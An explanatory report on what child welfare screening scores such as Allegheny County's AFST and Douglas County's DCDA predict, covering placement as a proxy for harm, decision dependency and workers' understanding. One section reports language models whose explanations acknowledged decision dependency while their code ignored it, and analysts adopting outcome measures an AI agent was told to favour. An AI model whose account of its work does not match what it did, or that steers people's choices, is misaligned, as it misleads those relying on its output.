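# What Risk Scores Predict and What Frontline Workers Believe They Predict

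## What does it mean to misread a risk score?

A risk score is a number computed from records that estimates how likely a specified future event is, or ranks cases by that likelihood. Public agencies give these scores to frontline staff who decide, for example, which families to investigate or who gets housing first. Developers build each score to predict one particular recorded event, but the person reading it may think it predicts something else, even when the score is calculated correctly.

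The best-studied cases come from child welfare. A report of suspected abuse or neglect to a child welfare agency is called a referral. The agency must either screen it in, which means opening an investigation, or screen it out, which means closing it without one. *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Hurley, 2018), a magazine article reprinted in the Irish Examiner, follows one referral in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. On November 30, 2016, a preschool teacher phoned the county hotline. A three-year-old girl had described a man bleeding and shaking on the floor of her home, and the teacher had seen on the news that the girl's mother's boyfriend had died there of an overdose.

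The call screener, Timothy Byrne, found allegations against the family going back to 2008, none of them substantiated. The new report fell short of the legal minimum for an investigation. He entered "Low risk" for the child's future wellbeing and "No safety threat" for her immediate safety. Then he ran the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which the county had introduced that August and which gives a score from 1 to 20. A colored bar on his screen showed 19. Byrne was skeptical at first, but he and his supervisor screened the referral in for investigation.

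Byrne had made two separate judgments, and the score of 19 was evidence against only one of them, "Low risk". The AFST predicts outcomes over the next two years and doesn't forecast what would happen that evening. Hurley told his readers that the score meant the top 5 percent of risk for "future abuse and neglect", which is a natural description but doesn't match what the developers built.

### How a score is made and who sees it

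Developers build a risk score from old records. For the version of the AFST that replaced Byrne's in late 2018, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, used records of children referred between April 2010 and July 2014. They chose to predict placement, an event the records could show, which means removal from home into out-of-home care, within two years of the referral. They kept the 45,801 records in which the agency had opened an investigation and attached 451 facts to each, such as earlier referrals and a parent's months in the county jail. A statistical procedure then found the weights on those facts that best separated the children who later entered care from those who did not.

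When a new referral comes in, the software applies the weights to the family's records to calculate a predicted probability for each child. The screener sees a score from 1 to 20, not the probability itself. To set the scores, the developers ranked the children's records by predicted probability and divided the ranking into 20 equal bands, so a score of 20 marks the highest 5 percent and a 19 marks the next 5 percent.

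According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), only the call screener and the supervisor, who makes the final decision, see the score. Investigators and courts do not. Screeners no longer see a number for every referral. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes a rule for referrals that score 18 to 20 and involve a child under 16. The screen shows "high-risk protocol", and the software screens the referral in unless a supervisor changes the decision. A screener who took Byrne's call today would see that label instead of the 19 that Byrne saw.

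### The thing that matters, the proxy, the target and the reading

The county cares about harm to children, as Erin Dalton, then a deputy director of its human services department, told the Associated Press (2017). She added, "There's not a perfect predictor to predict for that." Much harm goes unrecorded, but the agency records each removal, so placement serves as a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for something important that nobody records directly. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the unobserved outcome people care about and Y for the proxy a model predicts.

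The prediction target is a precise version of the proxy. It is the recorded event that developers train the model to forecast, within a given time window and for a given group. For the 2018 AFST, the target is placement within two years, among children whose referrals the agency investigated. Finally, the worker's reading is what the worker takes the score to mean.

Errors can occur at either end of this chain. Guerdan and colleagues analyze the gap between Y* and Y, which is a matter of model design, so careful reading of the score cannot close it. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a proxy for medical need. Its spending predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. A nurse who knew that the score predicted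 spending would still have had a poor guide to need, but would have known to look elsewhere for a better one.

A target misreading is a mismatch between what a score predicts and what a worker believes it predicts. A worker who reads a placement score as a measure of harm doesn't recognize that placement is a proxy for harm, and so has no reason to ask how good a proxy it is.

That belief is one part of a mental model, the set of beliefs a worker holds about what a tool predicts, what it uses and when it errs. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) use the term for beliefs that people build up through experience and rely on to explain and predict a tool's behavior. They observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. A worker can understand one part of a tool and know little about another. Most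 of these workers knew very little about the data behind the AFST, but some could say exactly what it forecast.

### Five ways a reading can miss the target

| Gap | What the score refers to | A misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Placement in out-of-home care | "Someone is abusing this child" |
| Time window | The next two years | "This child is in danger tonight" |
| Assumed decision | What tends to follow an investigation | "This is what happens if I close the referral" |
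| Scale | A rank among past referrals | "19 out of 20 is a 95 percent chance" |
| Person or group | The highest-scoring child on the referral | "This is the three-year-old's risk" |

Even official wording can be unclear about which event a score predicts. The county's 2024 summary describes the event as safety problems so serious that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. Its public web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, gives the same window but calls the event "harm". These events differ when a child suffers harm that never reaches a court.

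In 2016 it was even harder to tell which event a score predicted. As Vaithianathan and colleagues explain, the first AFST ran two models on every child. One forecast placement if the agency screened the referral in, and the other forecast another referral if the agency screened it out. The screener saw only the highest score across both models and all the children. If the three-year-old's two older siblings were also on the referral, the tool computed six scores and showed Byrne the largest. The 19 could have been a forecast of placement or of another referral, and it could have belonged to any of the three children. Even a perfectly trained screener could not have told from the number alone which event it predicted.

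To show which decision a score assumes, let X be the facts on record, Y the recorded outcome, and T the agency's decision, with T = 1 for an investigation and T = 0 for none. A screener who is considering closing a referral needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without an investigation for a family with those facts on record. A model fitted to all past referrals estimates E[Y | X], which blends the outcomes of investigated and closed referrals in whatever proportions the agency chose. A model fitted only to investigated referrals, like the 2018 AFST, estimates E[Y | X, T = 1].

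Invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Take 100 referrals with identical records. The agency investigated 80 of them, and 40 of those ended in placement. It closed the other 20, and one ended in placement. The chance of placement is then 50 percent given an investigation, 41 percent overall and 5 percent given closure. All three figures are correct, and only the last describes what followed when the agency did nothing. (Even that figure carries over to the next family only if the closed referrals resembled the investigated ones in every way that matters and the file does not show.)

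Zhang and Coston call the underlying problem decision dependency, meaning that the agency's own past decisions partly produced the outcomes in its records. One worker in the study by Kawakami and colleagues had noticed this independently, saying that the risk of removal "is inherently going to be increased by our involvement", since only the agency can remove a child.

A score of 19 is a rank rather than a probability. Among test records that scored 20 on the 2018 AFST, around 55 percent ended in placement. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a similar 1 to 20 score tested in Douglas County, Colorado, the Douglas County Decision Aide (DCDA), a 20 corresponded to a 35 percent chance of placement and scores below 9 to less than 5 percent. The Douglas County screen displayed these percentages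 beside the score, but in transcripts of staff meetings the workers discussed only the 1 to 20 number. This does not show that they mistook it for a probability, since they may have been content with a rank.

A referral takes the score of its highest-scoring child, so a screener worried about a toddler may be looking at a teenage brother's score. This rule also raises referral scores, because a family with several children has several chances at a high one. Bands 18 to 20 are defined to hold 15 percent of the children's records, yet Vaithianathan and colleagues put 24 percent of all referrals in the high-risk group. A band's placement rate describes the group as a whole, and close to half of the children with the highest possible score stayed out of care for the full two years.

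### Misreading a target and rejecting it

Of the staff decisions that agencies record, deference and overrides matter most here. Staff defer when they follow the score but would otherwise have decided differently, as Byrne and his supervisor did. An override is a recorded decision that goes against the recommendation of the tool or a rule attached to it. Overrides are common in Allegheny County. In the AFST's first full year, staff there screened in just 63 percent of the referrals that the tool had marked "mandatory" to investigate.

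The number of overrides alone doesn't show why supervisors made them. Two supervisors might screen out referrals with a score of 19 for different reasons, yet leave identical entries in the database. One misreads the score as a sign of immediate danger, looks for danger and finds none. The other understands that it predicts removal within two years but doesn't think that is a reason to send an investigator.

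Kawakami and colleagues found signs of both misreading and rejection. One supervisor worried that screeners might read the score simply as "risk", without considering that it need not mean immediate danger. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's worry about colleagues. The evidence of rejection is more direct. A screener correctly described the score as the risk of removal within two years, and said that this sometimes did not feel "super relevant" to the decision at hand. Some workers objected to basing screening decisions on long-term risk at all, while others accepted the idea but were unsure how to act on it.

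A clearer label or an hour of training might help the supervisor who misreads the score. The supervisor who rejects the target already knows what the score predicts, and would need a different score, a different rule or a persuasive argument that two-year risk belongs in the decision. County leaders have tended to see a third problem, a lack of trust. Dalton told Hurley that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation and that getting them to trust the score "is a process". That diagnosis is wrong for a worker who trusts the forecast but thinks it predicts the wrong thing.

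It would be just as mistaken to assume that misreading is the norm. In an early 2017 survey, 94 percent of Allegheny's call screeners said they understood what the score predicts and how to use it. People are poor judges of their own understanding, and the survey apparently didn't test it. Still, given that figure, the burden of proof is on anyone who says that screeners in general misunderstand what the score predicts.

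A worker can also misread a score while acting in line with it. If she screens in a case that scored 19 because she thinks the score means immediate danger, the record looks like proper use of the tool.

### What a worker can check

Agencies keep a person in charge of the decision partly so that someone can catch the tool's mistakes. That person can check a score only against what they think it predicts. A supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues how staff would puzzle together over a score of 19 when "we don't really see anything on this page" to justify it. The page listed the allegations. Mild allegations are a good reason to doubt a prediction that a child is in danger tonight, but a much weaker reason to doubt a forecast of removal within two years, which rests largely on the family's history.

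The 2016 case shows how easily this check can go wrong. The day after the call, a caseworker found the three-year-old apparently fine, and the next day she found working appliances and food in the refrigerator. At that point it looked to Hurley "as though the algorithm had struck out". Two months later, the agency learned that the mother had failed her three latest drug tests. It obtained an emergency order from a family court judge and removed all three children. A home visit in the first week could not have refuted a two-year forecast. The removal also does not prove that Byrne was wrong about the child's immediate safety. It resulted from an investigation that the agency would not have opened without the score of 19.

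Workers catch some errors without knowing well what a score predicts. During the AFST's first year, a software fault displayed wrong scores for some referrals. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), whose study the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarizes, found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Screeners also had the callers' accounts and the family's history, so they may have noticed when a score was badly out of line with that information. Comparing the score with that information helps little when the score is correct but the worker misunderstands what it predicts.

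## What do child welfare screening scores actually predict?

The AFST now in use predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, assuming that the agency investigates the referral. The DCDA also predicts removal within two years. Neither score estimates the probability that someone is harming the child now, or that someone will harm the child if the screener closes the referral. How far a score differs from those probabilities depends on which past records the developers used and how agencies and courts handled those families' cases.

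### From county records to a score

Allegheny County's screeners and supervisors have discretion over referrals that don't allege abuse or severe neglect. State law requires an investigation of those allegations to begin within 24 hours, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The discretionary referrals, which mainly allege neglect, made up 85 percent of those studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The AFST scores both groups, but a score can change the decision only for discretionary referrals, so screeners who weigh a score are usually considering a report of neglect.

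The tool looks up everyone named on the referral in a county database that links records from several public agencies. The first version used child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and public benefits records. For the second, Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped the benefits records, which no longer matched the data behind the original model, and added birth records and the allegations in the referral. Because the first version did not use the allegations, the score of 19 that Timothy Byrne saw in 2016 did not reflect what the preschool teacher had alleged.

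To weight the facts in the second version, the developers used lasso regression, which picks the weights β that minimize

prediction error + λ · Σ|β|

where λ sets the price of large weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero and so shortens the list of facts. Of the 451 candidates, 126 kept a weight. The developers had tried more complex methods too, and part of their reason for choosing lasso was that the county had to be able to check and maintain the model.

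The model was fitted on 32,224 records and tested on 13,577 others. It ranked a randomly chosen child who later entered care above a randomly chosen child who did not about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The developers had reported 77 to 78 percent for the first version, but that was too high because some siblings had been split between the fitting and testing data. All of these figures measure how well a model predicts placement, and they would be just as high if courts had predictably removed the wrong children.

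The county attaches a default decision to each end of the 1 to 20 scale. Under the high-risk protocol, a supervisor must justify in writing any decision to screen out a referral. The low-risk protocol recommends closing the referral. When the low-risk protocol began in late 2018, it applied to scores below 11 where every child was at least 12 years old, about 4 percent of referrals. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the county widened it in October 2019 to scores of 12 and below where no child is under seven. Under either protocol, screeners see a label instead of a number. Since both rules also depend on the children's ages, the label reflects county policy as well as predicted risk. For example, a referral whose only child is 17 can score 19 without receiving the high-risk label.

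### What each version forecasts

| Tool | Dates | What the score forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AFST, first version | August 2016 to November 2018 | Placement if screened in, or another referral if screened out, whichever score was higher |
| AFST, second version | From late 2018 | Placement within two years if screened in |
| AFST, third version | From July 2019 | Court-ordered removal within two years if screened in |
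| DCDA | Tested in a randomized trial | Placement within 24 months of the referral |

The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, to weight more than 100 facts about each child. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) defines the tool's placement target as the risk of placement within two years "if the referral is screened-in". The target has included that condition ever since.

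The model that forecast another referral was later dropped. A high score on it could mean that separated parents kept reporting each other in a custody dispute, which is a poor reason to investigate. Vaithianathan and colleagues also found that it overrepresented Black children, because racial disproportion is greatest at the reporting stage. Screening staff thought cases that scored high on this model were less suited to investigation, and in a comparison with hospital injury records it added nothing to the placement forecast. With only the placement model left, screeners at least know which event a score refers to.

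The third version of the AFST appears to be the one in use in 2026. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the AFST, call it the most recent version in an article they revised in May 2026. Allegheny County Department of Human Services says on its public page that the AFST is still in use, but does not give a version number. The third version has the same target as the second.

The two-year window also covers any removal in that time, including one that follows a new report about a different incident. For example, a child referred because of a dirty kitchen might enter care 20 months later because a parent has gone to prison, and a forecast of removal would still count as correct.

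### The Colorado version

Douglas County's human services department developed the DCDA with the research center in Auckland, New Zealand, that had worked on the AFST. According to Eiermann and colleagues, the DCDA applies lasso regression to 460 predictors from the state's child welfare system and public welfare eligibility records. It uses no criminal justice data about parents, so a mother's time in jail can raise a score in Allegheny County but not in Douglas County.

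The developers fitted the model to records from the Denver metropolitan area, excluding Douglas County. A Douglas family's score therefore reflects which families the neighboring counties separated. If Douglas officials remove children less readily than officials in those counties, the scores could overstate the risk of placement in Douglas, and workers could not tell this from the screen.

Of every 100 children with a DCDA score of 20, about 35 are placed within two years and 65 are not. The placement rate doesn't show whether those 65 were safe. Some may never have been in danger, while others may have suffered harm that nobody reported or that the agency dealt with by sending help to the home. A worker who calls them 65 false alarms is assuming that children who stay at home are safe. Similarly, children who score below 9 have a less than 5 percent chance of placement, but their chance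 of harm could be higher.

The two counties' scores aren't interchangeable either. The placement rate for a score of 20 was about 55 percent in Allegheny's test records, which all came from investigated referrals. The rate for the same score was much lower in the Colorado county.

### How past decisions get into the score

A formula shows how decision dependency works. Keep X for the facts on record and T for the screening decision, let Y be placement within two years, and write π(X) for the share of referrals with facts X that the agency investigated. The average outcome in the records is then

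E[Y | X] = π(X) · E[Y | X, T = 1] + (1 − π(X)) · E[Y | X, T = 0].

If the county starts to investigate more referrals of this kind, π(X) rises and the average moves toward the first term, even though the families are no different. Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that, among children referred between 2010 and 2014, 13 percent of those screened in entered care within two years, compared with 5 percent of those screened out and 9 percent overall. Part of the gap probably comes from screeners picking out families in more trouble, and part may come from removals that would not have happened without an investigation, but these averages don't show how much each contributes.

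A screener needs to forecast a new family's outcome both with an investigation, Y(1), and without one, Y(0). Only one of these outcomes can be observed for each family. The AFST's stated target is E[Y(1) | X], the probability of placement if the family is screened in, but the records only give E[Y | X, T = 1], the placement rate among families that past screeners chose to investigate. The two are equal only if the file contains everything that influenced both the screener's choice and the outcome. Suppose screeners tended to investigate when the caller sounded frightened, and frightened callers were often right. The file doesn't record how the caller sounded, so the model would overstate the risk for a family whose caller was calm.

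Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, also treat E[Y(0) | X] as the forecast that a screener needs, and set out three assumptions under which developers can estimate it:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision the agency actually took, and investigating one family doesn't change another family's outcome.
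- Exchangeability: the records contain every fact that influenced both the decision and the outcome without intervention.
- Positivity: every kind of referral in the data had some chance of being closed.

If all three assumptions hold, E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0], so developers can fit the model to closed referrals. Coston and colleagues call exchangeability untestable but think it may be reasonable in child welfare, since the records hold most of what screeners use. That may be optimistic, because the decision starts with a phone call and screeners may act on details from the call that the records leave out.

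Zhang and Coston give a second formula that produces the same result. It counts each investigated referral as zero and weights each closed one by w = 1 / P(T = 0 | X), so that E[Y(0) | X] = E[wY | X]. In the previous section's invented case of 100 identical referrals, the agency closed 20, and one of those ended in placement. Each closed referral gets a weight of 5, so that one placement counts as five placements in 100 referrals, or 5 percent.

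A score based on investigated referrals can overstate or understate the risk after a referral is closed without investigation, depending on the outcome it predicts. An investigation can lead directly to placement, so the score will usually overstate the chance of placement after a referral is closed. It can understate the chance of another referral. In the county's 2010 to 2014 records, 53 percent of children on closed referrals had another referral within two years, compared with 45 percent of those on investigated referrals. Help from the agency may have prevented some later referrals of the investigated children.

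Coston and colleagues, who predict whether a family will be referred again within six months, warn that an ordinary model will underestimate the risk for families whom past intervention helped. For example, a type of family might have a 60 percent chance of another referral if left alone and a 20 percent chance with help. If the agency helped 90 out of every 100, 18 of those 90 and six of the other ten would be referred again, so an ordinary model would estimate the risk at 24 percent. A screener who trusted that estimate might close the referral and leave the family facing a risk of 60 percent. Testing the model against the same records wouldn't expose the error, because 24 percent of these families were referred again, and a model that gave the correct answer of 60 percent would look less accurate.

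For that reason, Coston and colleagues also propose a different way to test models. It combines an estimate of how the agency made its past decisions with an estimate of the outcomes, and can still work if only one of the two is right. The choice of test also matters for fairness. They found that standard corrections that even out a model's errors between groups on recorded outcomes made those errors less even on outcomes without intervention.

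Fitting the AFST's placement model to closed referrals would not necessarily have been better. A family that nobody investigates has a low chance of placement partly because nobody is looking, so E[Y(0) | X] for placement could be close to zero even for a child in serious danger. Another referral is a better outcome to predict for closed cases, since neighbors and teachers can still call after the agency closes one. Because the developers predicted placement "if screened in", the score is something like a forecast of whether an investigation, or what comes after it, will turn up grounds for removal. That helps a screener decide whether to investigate, as long as they don't take it for a forecast of what happens if they close the referral.

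### Language models make the same mistake

Zhang and Coston tested whether large language models handle decision dependency when asked to write a risk model. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a prediction problem, a list of the variables and ten sample rows, and asked for working code. They sent each request to each model 30 times. In the child welfare version, which used synthetic hotline records, the correct target was the risk of another referral within six months if the screener closed the case. Another language model graded the code and the explanation without running the code. In one check, its verdicts on the code matched an author's in 104 of 105 cases.

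When the request contained no hint about the problem, the six models tested in August 2026 hit the correct target in none of 169 child welfare responses. Five newer models tested in September hit it in 34 of 150. Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 24 of those 34, from 30 responses. Claude Fable 5.1 accounted for seven, and the other three models for three combined.

In 86 of the newer models' 150 responses, the explanation mentioned that past screening had affected the outcomes, but the code ignored this. Of those 86 responses, 63 warned that their predictions were not for outcomes without intervention. A plain description of how screening affects outcomes and when staff would use the forecast fixed nearly all of the newer models' code, and about half of the older models' child welfare responses.

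Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic that makes it doubtful that a human analyst would catch the rest. In it, 92 percent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favor. A warning in the explanation is also easy to lose, because call screeners see the score as a number on a colored bar, without the paragraph describing what was left out.

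A model trained only on investigated referrals, like the 2018 AFST, would also fail this test, but in that case the developers chose and documented the target.

### The same harm can produce different scores

Even a perfect forecast of placement would not be a forecast of harm. Let H mean that someone is maltreating the child and R that the child's removal follows. For a family with facts X,

P(R | X) = P(H | X) · P(R | H, X) + P(no H | X) · P(R | no H, X).

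The score estimates the left-hand side of the equation. A screener who reads it as the chance of maltreatment is mistaking it for P(H | X), which is only one of the quantities on the right-hand side. The others describe how the agency and the courts respond, both when there is harm and when there isn't.

Suppose two families each have a 30 percent chance of harm. For the first family, the chance of removal is 50 percent if harm occurs and 2 percent if it doesn't. For the second, those chances are 20 percent and 1 percent.

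| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 30% | 30% |
| Removal if there is harm | 50% | 20% |
| Removal if there is no harm | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of removal | 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 16.4% | 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 6.7% |

The children in the two families are in equal danger, but the first family's risk of placement is about two and a half times the second's. Allegheny's average for investigated referrals is 13 percent, so the first family would look worse than average and the second better. The second family's chance of harm would have to be about 81 percent for its risk of placement to reach 16.4 percent.

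The removal rates could differ for reasons other than danger to the children. One family may live near a hospital whose doctors report every bruise, or come before a stricter judge. The other may have a grandmother who takes the children in before the agency needs to act. Such differences only add random error to the score if they are unrelated to what is in the families' records, but they do more damage when the two are correlated, because a history of closer official attention then raises a family's score as if it were a sign of danger.

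### The dispute over placement as a proxy

The developers accept that placement is only a proxy for harm, but it is a serious outcome. A caseworker can't remove a child without a court's approval, and Rittenhouse and colleagues describe removal as often a last resort, ordered when there are "imminent and unresolved concerns" for the child's safety. The threshold for substantiating an allegation or making another phone call is much lower.

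The court's role is a good argument against one kind of error, because if judges rarely approve unjustified removals, most removed children really were in danger. That is true of both invented families, where about nine in ten removals follow actual harm. The two families' scores still differ widely because judges see only the cases that an agency brings to court, and their approval doesn't help harmed children whose cases never get there.

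The developers' better evidence comes from outside the child welfare system. They matched the records of 47,305 referred children with records from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh to see whether children with high placement scores were also more likely to be injured. Among children in the top 5 percent of scores, 14.5 per 100 had a hospital or emergency visit for an injury, compared with 4.9 per 100 in the bottom half. The rates were 2.0 and 0.2 per 100 for injuries linked to abuse in the hospital data, and 1.0 and 0.1 for suicide attempts and self-harm. The scores were not associated with visits for cancer, which a measure of maltreatment would not be expected to predict.

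These results make it hard to argue that the score captures nothing but official behavior. A child welfare agency doesn't decide who breaks an arm. They also show how little a high score reveals about abusive injury in a particular child. A tenfold difference is large, but 98 of every 100 children in the riskiest group had no recorded visit for an abuse injury. (Neglect, the subject of most of the referrals that screeners decide, often leaves no injury for a hospital to treat.)

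Vaithianathan and colleagues repeated the exercise for the second version, comparing the whole high-risk group with everyone else, and found weaker links. The odds of an injury visit after a high-risk referral were 1.73 times the odds after other referrals, and for abuse injuries they were 1.46 times. The cancer check was less reassuring than before. The odds ratio for all children together was 1.23, which could easily be chance, but among children who weren't Black it was 1.68, slightly higher than the 1.60 for abuse injuries in the same group. Cancer is rare in children, so this could still be a fluke. Alternatively, some high-scoring families may use the hospital more, in which case part of the link with injuries has nothing to do with maltreatment.

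Researchers in California built a model closely based on Allegheny's and compared it with the risk questionnaire that the state's caseworkers already filled in. Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that, of the 7 percent of children whom the model ranked highest, 74.9 percent entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group selected using the questionnaire. The model's group also had more substantiated allegations (33.0 percent compared with 12.8 percent). The model is clearly better at finding children who will be heavily involved with the agency. But foster care placement and substantiation are both official decisions, so the comparison can't show whether the model is also better at finding children in danger.

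Critics mainly object that a model trained on removals predicts which children the agency removes, since only the agency, with a court's approval, can take a child into care. Allegheny County Department of Human Services listed this objection among its frequently asked questions in 2019, and Vaithianathan and colleagues call the concern valid in their technical report. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) extends the objection to the hospital evidence. Agencies tend to intervene in families they consider high-risk, and the intervention could itself affect the hospital records.

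Agency intervention could push the results in either direction. Removing a child from a violent home should prevent injuries and so make the score look less accurate than it is. But a caseworker who visits every week may send a child to the emergency room with an injury that another family would treat at home. Most of the hospital records date from before the AFST existed, so the scores can't have prompted the interventions. But families with high scores tend to have long agency histories, and the agency was already paying attention to them.

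The strongest support for the critics comes from a Michigan study by Baron and colleagues, which the tool's own developers cite. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the study found calls about Black children 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. This is the kind of gap shown by the two invented families, but in real data and between racial groups. The AFST doesn't use race as a predictor, but other facts in the records can carry some of the same information. The Michigan results may not hold in Allegheny County. Nobody can observe a child's potential for maltreatment directly, so Baron and colleagues had to use a proxy of their own, which was whether the agency opened another investigation within six months.

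## What do child welfare workers think the score tells them?

Some child welfare workers can say exactly what their county's score predicts, and others admit that they don't know. Researchers have recorded very few workers plainly mistaking the risk of placement for the risk of maltreatment, although people often summarize the research as showing that screeners make this mistake. The evidence comes mainly from a survey and a set of workplace observations in Allegheny County, and from recordings of team meetings in Douglas County. The researchers do not report asking workers any question with a right answer about what the score predicts, so readers have to infer what workers believe from how they rated their own understanding and from their remarks about the tool or particular cases.

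### What screeners say they understand

The finding that 94 percent of Allegheny screeners said they understood the score comes from Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned of how it had introduced the AFST. The consulting firm interviewed 23 administrators, supervisors and screeners just before the launch in August 2016, and a dozen people inside and outside the department about four months after it. The firm also surveyed the call screeners online twice. Sixteen of the 21 screeners responded in September 2016, and 18 responded in early 2017.

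Only the 2017 survey covered what the score predicts. Screeners rated how strongly they agreed with the statement "I understand what the score is predicting." Eight strongly agreed, nine agreed and one disagreed. Every full-time screener responded, so the result describes nearly the whole unit. But the answers don't show whether screeners understood the score correctly, because a screener who was confidently wrong would also have agreed.

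The evaluators may even have told screeners what the score predicts just before asking whether they understood it. In the table of results, the statement directly above this one concerns the tool's ability to assess "risk of future placement or re-referral", and the questionnaire may have had the same order.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services later wrote, in its 2019 list of frequently asked questions, that 94 percent of screeners "understand what the score is predicting". It based this claim on these answers but did not mention that they were the screeners' own opinion of their understanding.

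In the same survey, 16 of the 18 screeners agreed that they understood the content of the data sources behind the score. But when Kawakami and colleagues visited the same office about five years after the launch, most of the workers they met knew very little about those data, and one screener asked the interviewer how the tool worked. The comparison is rough, because some of the staff were new and the county had rebuilt the model in the meantime. Still, if screeners overrated their knowledge of the data behind the score in 2017, they could also have overrated their knowledge of what it predicts.

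A short multiple-choice test could properly measure what screeners think the score predicts. They would choose what a score of 19 forecasts, with options such as "someone is harming the child now", "someone will harm the child if we close the referral", "a court will remove a child within two years if we investigate" and "someone will report the family again". Marking the answers would be complicated because, in early 2017, the tool showed the higher of a placement score and a re-referral score, so either of the last two could have been right.

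The county's own descriptions would also make it harder to judge whether a worker's answer is right. In one answer on its 2019 list, the department defines the first version's placement score as the risk of placement if the referral is screened in. In another, it describes the same score as the likelihood of maltreatment so severe that the child would go into out-of-home care. A screener who said the score predicted serious abuse would be confusing placement, the proxy, with the abuse it stands for, but could cite an official document in support.

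### Workers who could name the target

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing workers during two visits to the call-screening office within two weeks. They acted as apprentices, sitting with workers who thought aloud as they made decisions. They saw screeners take 32 calls, but only seven led to a recommendation that involved the AFST. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with the tool over a total of an hour and a half.

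The researchers then interviewed all nine screeners and four supervisors. Interviews with the 12 people who agreed to be recorded averaged 47 minutes. The county had 23 screener positions in 2019, so the nine screeners were probably a large share of the unit. The researchers sorted what they had seen and heard into 1,529 short descriptive codes and grouped these into four themes. One theme was that workers knew the tool predicted something different from what they were trying to decide, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that they misunderstood it.

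One screener described the score as the risk of removal within two years and doubted its relevance. A screener whom the researchers call C6 had always heard the tool described as a way to find families who "typically slip through the cracks", but the families who kept scoring high were ones the agency already investigated again and again. C6 said of these families, "They're tripping on every single crack that they seem to encounter."

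C6 was criticizing the choice of removal as the target. A model that predicts removal will give high scores to families with long agency histories, whom an agency is unlikely to have missed. The county could reasonably reply that staff can know a family well and still close a referral they should have investigated. Before the county introduced the tool, staff screened out one in four of the children the model would have marked for investigation.

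It isn't clear how many of the 13 workers could have named the target. Kawakami and colleagues write that several workers saw little relevance in it, but they don't give a count. Two of the quotations they print mention removal within two years. One is from C6 and the other is unlabeled, probably to protect the speaker, so both could be from the same person. The supervisor who worried that screeners would overlook the difference between "risk" and immediate danger must also have understood the target, so at least two people did, and probably more.

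During a randomized trial of the DCDA, Douglas County assigned some of its review teams to see the score and others to work without it. Each team discussed a family's history and the new report and formed an initial view before opening any score. The county videotaped 52 of these meetings for Eiermann and colleagues, and 41 of the recordings were usable. In those meetings, the teams reviewed 207 referrals, spending an average of about 12 minutes on each.

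These recordings show what workers told each other about the score during ordinary work, with no interviewer asking about it. They can't show what a silent team member believed. Only some of the 207 referrals went to teams with access to the score, so there were fewer conversations about a score than the total suggests. The researchers told speakers apart by things like clothing and could not follow anyone from one meeting to the next, so they couldn't count how many individuals understood the tool. The workers also knew that researchers would watch.

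At most of the meetings, one person could explain what the scores meant. One caseworker expected the tool to rate a child as "at future risk of placement because she was in placement already", correctly identifying placement as the event it predicts. Another, discussing a child injured in an altercation with their mother, said the team would investigate whatever the score, but that without the family's long history the score "would be a 1". This caseworker understood that a child could be hurt now and still have the lowest possible score.

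### Workers who could not say

Other people in the Douglas meetings had only a vague idea of what the score meant, or none. One said that a high score meant "there's a lot of risk factors", which describes the model's inputs but not what it predicts. Some said they didn't understand the scores, and some admitted they hadn't read the training materials. One compared the materials to the papers that graduate students skim for the introduction, results and discussion.

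These admissions are direct evidence that the workers didn't know what the score predicts, because they were describing themselves and had little reason to understate their knowledge. But a worker who doesn't know what the score predicts doesn't necessarily believe it predicts something else. The workers were also new to the tool, since Eiermann and colleagues started collecting recordings soon after the county introduced the DCDA. Its staff may have learned more since then.

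Workers' vague readings of the score cause the most trouble in the middle of the scale. After a long discussion of a complicated referral, one team opened the score and found an 8. A caseworker said that this was probably how the team felt too: "It's like, eh?" The team took the 8 to mean that the case could go either way, although the screen also showed that an 8 meant a less than 5 percent chance of placement.

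Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and added, "I don't know what that means." A third described mid-range scores as "useless". Allegheny workers generally disregarded middling scores, such as those from 10 to 14, and one screener said supervisors complained that these "yellow reports" drove them crazy.

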